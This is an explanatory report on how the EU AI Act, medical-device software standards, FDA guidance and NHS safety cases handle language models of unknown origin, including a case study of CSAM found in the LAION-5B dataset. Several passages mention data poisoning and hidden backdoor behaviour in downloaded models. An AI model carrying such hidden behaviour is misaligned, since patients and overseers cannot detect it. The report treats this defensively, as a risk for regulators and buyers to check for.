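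The exemption exists because openness is supposed to provide transparency. A buyer can learn more about the architecture from the published weights than from most documentation, but as the Commission concedes, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. The act therefore still requires a copyright policy and a public summary for open models. However, the exemption removes, among other things, the more detailed description of provenance that companies building on the model would have received.

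The same developer may therefore owe the public no downstream documentation under Article 53 but still owe a written agreement under Article 25(4) to any high-risk provider it supplies. The download site takes on neither duty merely by hosting the file, because under the guidelines the party that developed and uploaded the model is responsible. An anonymous developer is thus still a provider in law, but its duties can be enforced only if someone can identify it.

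### If nobody knows how much computing the model took

Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model may become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission regards this threshold as an indication of a significant change in the model, and expects few modifications to reach it at present.

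If the modifier cannot be expected to know how many operations were used to train the original model, and cannot estimate the number, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the small firm's downloaded model has 8 billion parameters, and the firm fine-tunes it on 20,000 conversations of 1,500 tokens each, going through them three times. That makes 90 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning takes

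6 × (8 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^7) ≈ 4.3 × 10^18 operations.

The lower threshold is nearly 8,000 times this amount, so the firm does not become the model's provider. It is still the provider of the assistant and must account for its fine-tuning data under Article 10.

The substitute threshold matters more when a company uses a lot of compute to modify a model. A company might train the same model on a large medical library, using 10^23 operations. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23, so the company stays below it. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^22, and the same training makes the company a provider.

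Not knowing the original model's training compute therefore usually counts against the modifier. The Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose only above 10^23 operations, so the substitute is about the lowest threshold such a model could have. This gives the modifier a good reason to look for the true figure, but gives the original developer no reason to disclose it. The rule also works only if the modifier can tell whether the original is a model with systemic risk. The company with the medical library would be a provider if the original is not such a model, but would fall well short of the threshold if it is.

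A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the new data it used, not the original training. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the risks.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a modifier would be unwise to ignore them.

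### If the developer has kept out of Europe

Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU normally remains the model's provider when another company brings it into the EU as part of a product. But if the developer has "in a clear and unequivocal way" excluded use and distribution in the EU, including inside other products, the company that built the product becomes the provider of the model as well.

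Suppose the small firm is in Canada and obtains a model there from an American developer.

| How the developer supplied the model | Provider of the model | Provider of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In Canada, with no mention of the EU | The American developer | The firm |
| In Canada, under a licence that clearly excludes the EU | The firm | The firm |

In the second case, once the firm sells the assistant to a hospital in Lyon, it must produce the Article 53 documentation for a model it did not train. The documentation has to describe the training process and where the data came from, but the American developer holds those records and has no duty to share them. The licence forbids use in the EU, so the firm has presumably broken it, and the open-source exemption is unlikely to help because a licence with that restriction is not free in the Commission's sense.

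There is a good case for the rule, because without it a model could reach European patients with nobody responsible for it, or the duty would fall on a developer that had done what it could to stay out of Europe. In practice the default is refusal, since a careful firm will choose another model.

This is odd compared with the rule on modifiers, though. A company that retrains a model heavily has to document only its changes, but the guidelines set no such limit for a company that integrates an unchanged model whose developer has excluded it from the EU market. It is also odd that the integrating company would have less to prove, while knowing no more about the model, if the developer had said nothing about Europe, because even an anonymous developer would then remain the model's provider on paper.

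### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

Developers of the most advanced models must provide more evidence than other developers. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer can argue otherwise, but it has the burden of persuading the European Commission, which decides. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

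Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that prefers its own method must explain to the Commission why that method is adequate.

The code normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the developer of a "similarly safe or safer" model can also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents.

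This saves repeated work. A company that releases a slightly smaller version of a model it evaluated last month would learn little from hiring the same evaluators again. Benchmark scores for the comparison are easy to obtain, but to conclude that the new model is no riskier, the company also needs to know how the older one works, what it tends to do and which safeguards protected it when evaluators found it acceptable. It should know all this about its own earlier models. For an open-weight model from another company, it can at least examine the parameters, but a rival's closed model would usually be a poor choice for comparison.

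Matching benchmark scores are also weak evidence against sabotage, since the model that Souly and colleagues poisoned scored normally. A developer that trains a successor on newly collected text would still have to check that text, even if the two models look similar.

The small firm can't use this rule for its assistant, which is a product under the high-risk rules and not a frontier model. It also can't use the same reasoning to claim that its anonymous model is as safe as a famous one with similar scores, because it knows too little about how either model was trained.

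### Where the information stops

Schnurr's paper gives the fullest account of how the act's information duties might work or fail. He describes three supply chains, and the assistant could easily belong to any of them.

In the simplest case, the firm builds on a general-purpose system that contains another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot has contained OpenAI's GPT. The firm deals with the system's maker, which may lack full information about the model. Article 25(4) mentions agreements only between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, and does not cover what the suppliers owe one another.

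A cloud service can separate the firm from more of its suppliers. Suppose the firm rents a model through a cloud company, fine-tunes it there on data from a specialist vendor, and lets it look up the hospital's guidelines as it writes. The firm has a contract with the cloud company but may not have one with the model's developer. If the developer discovers that the model mishandles negation, so that "no chest pain" sometimes becomes "chest pain", it may tell the cloud company without knowing that the firm exists. The cloud company may not know that the fine-tuned model writes medical notes. The firm may also be unable to see the service's internal logs, although the act requires high-risk systems to record events that could reveal a risk.

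Even who modified the model can be hard to determine. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface. The customer might therefore supply all the new data without clearly being the modifier.

The most difficult chain involves agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. Suppose the firm upgrades the assistant so that it searches the web for unfamiliar drug names. The link to a website exists only while the assistant is running, and the site's owner may not know that a medical product depends on the site. The owner is very unlikely to sign an agreement with the firm. The open-source exemption does not clearly apply either, since most free websites are not under an open-source licence. Each answer may also differ from the last, so the firm cannot rely on a single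 inspection. Interactions between agents may create further risks that none of the individual models has.

Schnurr considers two ways for information to reach the provider. It could come directly from every supplier, which fits the wording of Article 25(4) but would require the provider to find and contract with companies it has never heard of. Or it could pass along the chain, with each company collecting what it needs from its own suppliers. He prefers the chain because it uses existing contracts, and this seems sensible for cloud services. However, any company in the chain may still fail to report a fault, and he acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely leaves the obligations of suppliers further up the chain unspecified.

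Schnurr's narrower proposal is more doubtful. He would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider about the product. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. This would protect the website owner, who never agreed to support a medical product. But people usually download open-weight models without any contract about the product they are building. The developers of these models would therefore mostly escape the duty, and the legislators' decision to deny general-purpose models the open-source exemption would have little effect. Schnurr reasonably worries that broad duties could lead suppliers to withdraw from areas such as medicine, but under his reading the high-risk provider would have the same burden and fewer suppliers would have to help.

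(CERRE's project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and narrower duties would suit companies that supply AI. CERRE says that its members bear no responsibility for the paper and that the views are the author's own.)

Some of Schnurr's other suggestions would help whichever reading prevails. Suppliers should announce updates and newly discovered faults without being asked, because customers cannot request information they don't know exists. Customers should also be able to ask questions, but only about what they need to meet a specific duty, so that suppliers are not overwhelmed with requests. Very sensitive material, such as how a developer obtained its data, could go to a regulator or a trusted third party that would check it without passing it on. Schnurr thinks further guidance would be needed for the regulator to receive it in the provider's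 place, because the article describes the duty as one owed to the provider.

An untraceable website is still not a reliable source. The firm could avoid much of the problem by limiting the assistant to a few drug databases whose owners have signed agreements. The assistant would then find fewer answers, but the firm could show where each one came from.

### Enforcement and the missing guidelines

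Enforcement has begun with the model developers. Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026) that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission had sent the requests in late August and did not name the companies. A request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law, and Arab 48 mentioned no penalties. Still, the Commission can now make a known developer produce evidence, which the small firm cannot do.

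Companies in the rest of the chain are still waiting for guidance. In December 2025 the Commission promised several sets of guidelines for 2026, including one on value-chain responsibilities, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. The Commission published the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* on 20 July 2026, but by late October there was no sign of the value-chain guidelines. Those could settle whether a supplier without a direct contract owes the firm anything. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms. A firm negotiating now for a product it hopes to sell in 2028 would be safer writing its information rights into each contract than relying on Article 25(4).

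## Unknown software components in medical devices and hospitals

Medical regulators had rules for software components of unknown origin long before the EU regulated AI. These rules generally let a manufacturer use software that it did not write and cannot fully inspect, as long as it identifies the software, tests it and limits the harm a failure could do. Regulators had in mind operating systems and code libraries, which stay the same until somebody installs an update. A language model running on its supplier's computers may change without any action by the hospital.

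### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for two kinds of component. One is generally available software that was not developed for use in the medical device. The other is older software that lacks adequate records of its development, which can include a manufacturer's own code. The term is slightly misleading, because a component can be SOUP even if its maker is known. Microsoft Windows qualifies, and so does the language model in the small firm's note-writing assistant, whether or not its developer is anonymous.

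A manufacturer's duties depend on the harm a failure could cause. Software is Class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. If it can, it is Class B when the possible injury is not serious, and Class C when the possible result is death or serious injury.

| Duty | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify each SOUP component by title, manufacturer and version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
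| Plan how to handle its updates, fixes and eventual obsolescence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specify what it must do and how well | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specify the hardware and software it needs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review the supplier's published list of faults, if a failure could contribute to a hazard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identify which parts must stay separate to control a risk, and ensure that they do | No | No | Yes |

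The review of known faults works well for ordinary software. Suppose the maintainers of the firm's audio library list a bug that drops the last second of a recording when a microphone disconnects. The firm would ask whether this could cut off a sentence about an allergy, then fix the bug or work around it. But the standard requires the firm only to check any list the supplier publishes, not to obtain one. An anonymous account publishes no list of its model's faults, so the firm could complete the review without examining any.

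The choice of class creates another weakness. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, a manufacturer choosing a class must assume that the software will fail, but may take account of protections outside the software, including healthcare procedures. The firm could therefore put the assistant in Class A by arguing that a doctor checks every draft, so a false statement will not reach the patient's record. It would then have no duty under the standard to specify what the model must do. Relying on the doctor's check would thus reduce what the firm has to find out about the model. If doctors check carelessly, the hospital would lack both a reliable check and the information the firm would otherwise have had to gather.

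The standard also addresses only process. Its publisher, IEC (2006), states that it does not cover the validation or final release of a device, even one that consists entirely of software. A firm could follow it faithfully without showing that the notes are accurate.

The current edition of IEC 62304 dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. Sources disagree about when a second edition will arrive. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2 changes* claims the final draft stage began in May 2026 and the text is now stable. The Johner Institute reported in July that the working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another committee draft, with publication perhaps in 2029. The later date is more credible, partly because IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 medical software changes* cites a second German body that also expected a new committee draft. IntuitionLabs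 adds that the July working draft confines AI to an annex with no new mandatory requirements, so even the new edition may not specify what the firm should do about its model.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these components "off-the-shelf software", which its *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) defines as generally available components over which the device manufacturer cannot claim complete life-cycle control. The manufacturer gives up that control but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. The guidance is not binding, but a company that doesn't follow it must satisfy the FDA some other way.

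For every device that goes through its review, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide:

- a description of the component, including its maker, exact version and expected limitations, and why it suits this device;
- an assessment showing that the manufacturer has reduced the risks appropriately;
- test plans and results for the exact version in the device, with a current list of defects.

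A device needs "Enhanced" documentation if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. The Johner Institute lists other triggers, such as use in blood transfusion. For these devices, the manufacturer should also assure the FDA that the component's developer used suitable methods, for example by reviewing the developer's design and testing records. The manufacturer should show how it would keep the device working if the developer changed the component or stopped supporting it. For lower-risk devices, the manufacturer keeps such information in its own files, and the FDA may ask for more.

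The FDA assesses risk before taking protective measures into account. Leaving an allergy out of a clinical note could plausibly kill someone, so if the assistant counts as a device in the United States, the firm would probably need Enhanced documentation even though a doctor checks the drafts. The FDA's order suits an unverified input better than IEC 62304's, because the evidence should also establish whether the doctor's check works.

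The small firm can't get assurance by reviewing an anonymous developer's records. That alone does not rule out the model, because the FDA says a component "may not be appropriate" only if such assurance is impossible and the risk remaining after protective measures is also unacceptable. The firm could still argue that its safeguards are strong enough, but its case would depend entirely on them.

A known developer may have good records but not want its customers to see them. The FDA lets such a developer send confidential details of its development and testing directly to the agency in a master file, so the FDA can examine evidence that the device manufacturer never sees. This is similar to Schnurr's suggestion that suppliers under the EU's AI Act give sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party. However, master files are voluntary, and a general-purpose AI company with few medical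 customers may not think one is worth the effort.

The FDA first issued the guidance in 1999, and its definition gives operating systems and printer libraries as examples. A general-purpose language model also fits the definition, but the recommended tests suit it less well, because a list of known bugs is little help in estimating how often a model's output is fabricated. The agency has been working on AI separately. In November 2024 it asked outside advisers about devices that use generative AI, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends describing the data used to develop and test a model. Neither step created a binding evidence standard for language models that device manufacturers obtain from others.

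### Two safety cases in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has the manufacturer and the hospital each write a safety case. The manufacturer follows the standard DCB0129, and the organisation that deploys the product follows DCB0160. The NHS introduced both standards in 2009 and last revised them in 2018. Both standards cover health IT systems, including products that are not medical devices.

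Each party writes a plan for managing clinical risks, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The hazard log records each way the product could harm a patient, with its causes, the controls against it and the risk that remains. Each party also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who signs off the product as clinically safe. The manufacturer's officer works for the manufacturer, so the sign-off is not an independent check, although the officer puts a professional reputation behind it.

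A hospital starts with the manufacturer's safety case and adds the risks that arise from its own clinics and staff. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a deploying organisation has a right to ask for the manufacturer's safety case report, and the manufacturer must share it. The report should list the controls built into the product and any "transferred" controls, which the manufacturer relies on the hospital to carry out.

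A supplier may even draft part of the hospital's safety case. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has spaces for the hospital's name and commits the hospital to keeping its own hazard log, with local factors and controls. This saves the hospital's safety officer time, and the supplier probably knows which documents matter. But a second safety case is useful mainly because its author might notice something the first author missed, which is less likely if the first author also wrote the outline.

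The standards have less legal force than hospitals might assume. The same advice service tells adopters in *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* that following them is "legally required". NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states more precisely that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which means taking them into account. Parliament has since replaced this wording with a duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and has allowed the duty to be extended to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers for future versions of the standards. For now, the small firm's strongest reason to comply is probably that hospitals may otherwise refuse to buy from it.

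### The assistant in both safety cases

Suppose the hospital is in England and the assistant is a medical device. The firm has to deal with the downloaded model as SOUP before it can finish its own safety case. It can identify the model by the file's hash and download date, but it has to leave the manufacturer's name blank or enter an account name. It could require the model to produce a note within 20 seconds, with invented statements in no more than 2% of notes. If the model has 8 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, it needs at least 16 gigabytes of memory. There is no published fault list, so the firm has to find the faults itself.

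One hazard is that a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft note omits it, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. The two safety cases might treat it as follows:

| | The firm, under DCB0129 | The hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | The recogniser mishears the word; the model leaves the sentence out; the model has hidden behaviour | Noisy rooms, patients who speak through interpreters, doctors who are running late |
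| Controls | The screen shows a warning if the allergy section is empty; a doctor must check the draft (transferred) | Training on the check; enough time in each appointment to do it; comparison with the existing allergy record |
| Evidence | Tests on recorded consultations with known allergies | A trial in its own clinics, including drafts from which testers have deleted an allergy |
| Who signs | The firm's clinical safety officer | The hospital's clinical safety officer |

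The transferred control is where this arrangement is most likely to go wrong. Suppose the assistant omits 2% of the allergies that patients mention, and the firm assumes that doctors will catch 90% of the omissions. It reports a remaining rate of

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If the hospital takes 0.2% as the product's error rate and then lowers it to account for the doctors' check, it arrives at 0.02%, which is ten times too low because it has counted the same check twice. If its doctors are also busier than the firm assumed and catch only 60% of errors, the true rate is 0.8%, or 40 times the hospital's estimate. To avoid this, the hospital needs the firm's error rate before any transferred control, and it has to measure how well its own doctors catch errors.

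Neither officer can rule out hidden behaviour in the model, so the firm would have to rely on the doctor's check for that as well. The hospital should at least be able to see in the firm's report that the model came from an anonymous account. If the report lists only "a large language model", the hospital can't judge how much depends on its own check.

### Which note-writing tools the NHS accepts

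The firm has to treat its model as SOUP only if the assistant is a medical device, and the NHS has changed its advice on when that is the case several times. NHS England issued its first detailed guidance on AI note-writing products on 27 April 2025. Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the guidance followed the view of Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), that a transcription tool becomes a device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose.

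The June 2025 notice more bluntly told practices not to use non-compliant products. According to SSLMCs' summary, any product that summarises consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status, and the organisation using it first had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment. Class 1 is the lowest class, and manufacturers generally declare their own compliance with it. The requirement therefore made suppliers accept legal responsibility, but it did not usually require an outside examiner to check the product before it was used with patients.

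NHS England published a second version of its guidance in March 2026, according to Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026), and has since issued a third that follows newer MHRA advice. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England says that products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are medical devices, and tells buyers to pay close attention to what a product can do. This puts more weight on intended purpose than the June notice did. A hospital may need to reconsider a product's status whenever the supplier adds a feature. For example, an assistant that starts suggesting a diagnosis at the end of each note has probably become a medical device.

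A supplier that concludes its product is not a medical device can avoid IEC 62304, but DCB0129 and DCB0160 still apply because the product is a health IT system. The hospital can then no longer rely on the supplier's specific duties about SOUP under IEC 62304 and has to ask for the same information through the safety case.

### How often the safety cases exist

Many NHS organisations use digital products for which they have no complete safety case. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports on a study based on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The 178 organisations that gave usable answers reported 14,747 deployments of digital products, of which more than 10,000 (70%) had no documented assurance. In the median organisation, 25.6% of products were fully assured.

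These figures count documents and do not measure injuries. The organisations supplied the answers themselves, and some may have lost track of paperwork that exists, but such losses would have to be very common to explain a gap this large. One of the study's leaders is head of safety at Curistica, a consultancy that works on clinical safety.

The hospital's half of the safety evidence may be the weaker one. James Paget University Hospitals' *FOI reply 3195* lists 29 systems with a safety case from the manufacturer but none from the hospital trust, and only one system with a safety case from the trust but none from the manufacturer. Other trusts may differ, but one would expect this pattern if a manufacturer writes one report for all its customers while each hospital must write a report for every product it uses.

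Hospitals have few people to do this work. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* puts the average organisation's clinical safety capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 full-time officers. The study's figures work out at about 83 deployments per organisation, or roughly 75 for each full-time officer. An officer who works 220 days a year and does nothing else has about three days for each product. That might be enough for an appointment-booking system that rarely changes, but it is hardly enough for a note-writing assistant whose hospital trial needs someone to check several hundred drafts.

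Enforcement does little to make up for this. According to BMJ Group, researchers writing in *BMJ Innovations* found that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance with the standards. NHS England does check suppliers centrally in some cases. Under the buying arrangements it describes in *Clinical Safety*, a supplier must submit its plan, hazard log and safety case report, and NHS England issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" only after reviewing and signing them off, so the supplier bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. For note-writing products, however, its registry relies on suppliers to certify themselves. A central review of these products would save each hospital from having to examine the same model, although hospitals would still have to test how it performs in their own clinics.

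NHS England is reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified AI as a gap. The public consultation that followed closed on 11 September 2026, according to the standard's catalogue entry, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach.

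The consultation may not do much about unverified models. NHS England says that any changes to the standards will probably come from answers to the second part of its questionnaire, but the questions about AI and connections to third-party systems are in the third part, on guidance and wider support. The AI question is only whether the implementation guidance should cover AI, so the most likely result is more advice rather than a new duty to find out where a model came from. Another question is whether old systems that never met the standards could have lighter requirements if they are "proven in use". Lighter requirements would appeal to a hospital with dozens of undocumented systems, but they would reward hospitals that used products for years without recording what went wrong.

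### When the supplier changes the model

All these rules rely on a version number referring to something fixed. IEC 62304 requires the version of each SOUP component, and the FDA wants manufacturers to validate the device with every version they allow. Whether a language model's version number refers to something fixed depends on how the firm obtains the model.

| How the firm gets the model | Can it identify the version? | Does it know about changes? |
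|---|---|---|
| Downloads a file and runs it | Yes, by its hash | Yes, because the firm makes them |
| Rents a fixed version, with notice of changes in the contract | By the supplier's label | Yes, if the supplier keeps its word |
| Rents a service that the supplier may update at any time | No | Perhaps not |

The traditional method therefore works fairly well for a downloaded file, even one from an anonymous account. A model rented from a famous company may have far better documentation but be harder to keep under control, so a buyer has to ask about origin and stability separately.

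A firm can rent a fixed version of a component as long as the contract gives it time to retest before changing versions. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the FDA's questions about obsolescence apply here. The FDA asks whether the old component will remain available for devices already in use and whether there is a plan for replacing it. A firm that needs two months to test a new version and update its safety case should not accept one month's notice.

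A service that the supplier can update at any time is harder to manage. The FDA recommends testing the whole system when a component changes, because unfamiliar code may affect other parts of the device, but a manufacturer that doesn't know about a change won't know when to test. American law also lets the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, but this doesn't help when the supplier makes a change without telling the manufacturer.

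The hospital could instead watch for the effects of a change. Suppose the assistant normally puts an invented statement in 1% of notes, and a silent update raises this to 3%. Each month, a doctor checks 200 notes against the recordings, and the hospital investigates if 5 or more contain invented statements. If the assistant hasn't changed, the hospital would get a false alarm in about 5% of months. After the update, it would have about a 28% chance of missing the increase in the first month, and about an 8% chance of missing it two months in a row. If its doctors use the assistant for 10,000 notes a month, each month of delay adds about 200 notes with invented statements.

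The firm can check more cheaply whether the model has changed. It could run the same twenty recordings through the assistant every night and compare the drafts with stored ones. Some services give slightly different answers to identical input even without an update, so the firm would have to compare the medical facts in the drafts rather than the exact wording. A difference would mean that the firm's old test results may no longer apply, though not that the new model is worse. This method would miss an update that affects only cases unlike the twenty recordings, so the hospital would still need its monthly sample.

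*Managing changes to medical devices after adoption*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, makes a device's developer legally responsible for managing changes to it. Here the developer is the firm, not the supplier that silently changed the model. The firm then has to warn its customers. Safehand, a clinical safety consultancy, recommends in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 5* (2025) that DCB0129 explicitly require manufacturers to notify hospitals promptly of safety problems. Under its proposal, the notice would explain the problem, the possible effect on patients, any workaround and when to expect a fix. This would help the hospital once the firm knows of a problem, but it would not make the model's supplier tell the firm, so the firm needs a similar clause in its contract with the supplier.

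The FDA's older advice suggests a sensible default, which is that a device should ideally check at start-up that it has the correct software and, if not, warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. An assistant that runs a downloaded model can check this by comparing hashes. With a rented model, it can check only the version label that the supplier reports, so the hospital would have to rely on the nightly recordings to detect changes the label doesn't show. Shutting down a heart monitor could endanger a patient, but the safe state for a note-writing assistant is a doctor typing the notes, so the hospital can stop using it until the firm has tested the new version.

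## Illegal images in the LAION-5B dataset

Withdrawing a dataset is harder than switching off a note-writing assistant, because other people may already have copied it and trained models on it. The publisher of LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, withdrew it after a researcher showed in December 2023 that some of its entries led to images of child sexual abuse. The publisher had filtered the dataset, warned users about it and left every entry open to inspection. But companies had already built products on it, although no one had established that its contents were legal.

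### What LAION published

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, assembled the dataset in 2022 from Common Crawl, a public index of the web. It had about 5.85 billion entries but contained no images. David Thiel, who investigated the dataset at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that each entry gave an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few estimates, such as how likely it was to be sexually explicit. Anyone training a model on the dataset had to download the images from those addresses. LAION could therefore say that it had never distributed an illegal image, although a developer who followed the links could end up storing some.

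The best-known models trained on parts of the dataset were the Stable Diffusion image generators. Stability AI funded the dataset's development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Google used an earlier, smaller LAION dataset for the first research version of its Imagen model. OpenAI said it did not use LAION data, according to Fortune (2023), which added that it was not always clear which generators did.

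LAION's filter used a machine-learning model to compare each image with a list of unwanted keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model hasn't learned to recognise. When LAION released the dataset, it warned that it could not exclude harmful content and advised against using the dataset for finished industrial products.

Other warnings were more specific. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and the team had removed the entry anyway.

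### Counting images that researchers may not view

Most American institutions, including Stanford, may not lawfully view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to verify it. Because the researchers could not open the links to check the images, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mostly on hashes. Some were cryptographic hashes, like those ETSI recommends for model files. Others were perceptual hashes, which encode how an image looks and can still match after someone resizes or compresses it.

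Thiel began with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be explicit. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. He passed matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view the images and could rule out false matches. He then searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates.

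PhotoDNA recognises only known images. To look for others, Thiel ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn in a temporary cloud environment and sent its strongest results to C3P. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material, also gave him a database of cryptographic hashes to compare with those already in the dataset.

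The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the investigation covered more than 32 million entries and identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. Some of the others may also have been CSAM, since C3P could not classify every image and many links had stopped working.

Random sampling would have been even less effective here than against the 250 poisoned documents, since a sample of 3,000 entries had about a 0.05% chance of including a confirmed illegal image. Checking all 5.85 billion entries with Thiel's tool, PhotoDNA, was also impractical, because it would have taken about 37 years at the default limit of five queries a second.

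### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and described the withdrawal as temporary (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because earlier notice lets a publisher act sooner. However, Thiel said he began investigating when someone from outside came to him after failing to get anyone to act on similar concerns.

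The takedown did not affect copies of the dataset that other people held, or models trained on it. Thiel estimated that developers had probably built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had released. Stanford recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing any such models that lacked safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face only around the end of August 2024.

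If LAION had deleted only the suspected links from LAION-5B, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of illegal images. To prevent this, LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries when it made Re-LAION-5B, the version it released on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

| Count | Entries | How someone arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected, December 2023 | 3,226 | Perceptual and cryptographic hashes, similarity searches and a classifier |
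| Confirmed, December 2023 | 1,008 | Validation by outside bodies such as C3P |
| Removed as suspected links, August 2024 | 2,236 | Matches with hash lists from C3P, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel |
| Removed from the main cleaned version, August 2024 | About 65 million | A very high explicitness score combined with suspicious words in the text |

LAION could do this without opening any links because it had obtained hashes of the original images in early 2023, as a precaution against data poisoning. It compared these with more than 16 million hashes from C3P and the IWF. The three sets of matches add up to 2,861, which presumably counts some entries more than once because they were on more than one list.

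LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says most of the links Stanford had not confirmed were probably dead. Stanford called its larger count of suspected instances "a significant undercount". The two claims can both be true because LAION's figure is a limit only on how many entries matched the lists, while Stanford's warning also covers images that nobody had listed and images that had disappeared from the web after developers downloaded them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead. He thought the true number might be 30–50% higher than he could measure, though his gut feeling was two to five times.

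LAION goes too far when it says its result refutes estimates of many thousands of illegal images. A cryptographic hash misses a known image if someone has changed a single pixel, and hash lists include only images that a child-safety body has seen. The removal of 65 million entries probably took out some of the images that hash matching missed, but nobody knows how many. LAION still advises against using even the cleaned version in industry.

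### Who had to prove what

LAION had produced a filter and a warning, but it did not have to convince anyone that they were adequate before releasing the dataset for anyone to use. LAION advised against industrial use, which left model developers to do their own checks. Google audited the smaller dataset, found pornography and racist slurs, and kept its first Imagen model private. Stability AI said that it had trained its models on a filtered subset and that Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5.

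Hugging Face told 404 Media that its users are responsible for what they upload, and that it scans uploads and acts on reports. It said the problem was harder with LAION-5B because the dataset consisted of links to other sites. That is a fair point about scanning, but it doesn't explain why a report about a specific entry went unanswered for seven months.

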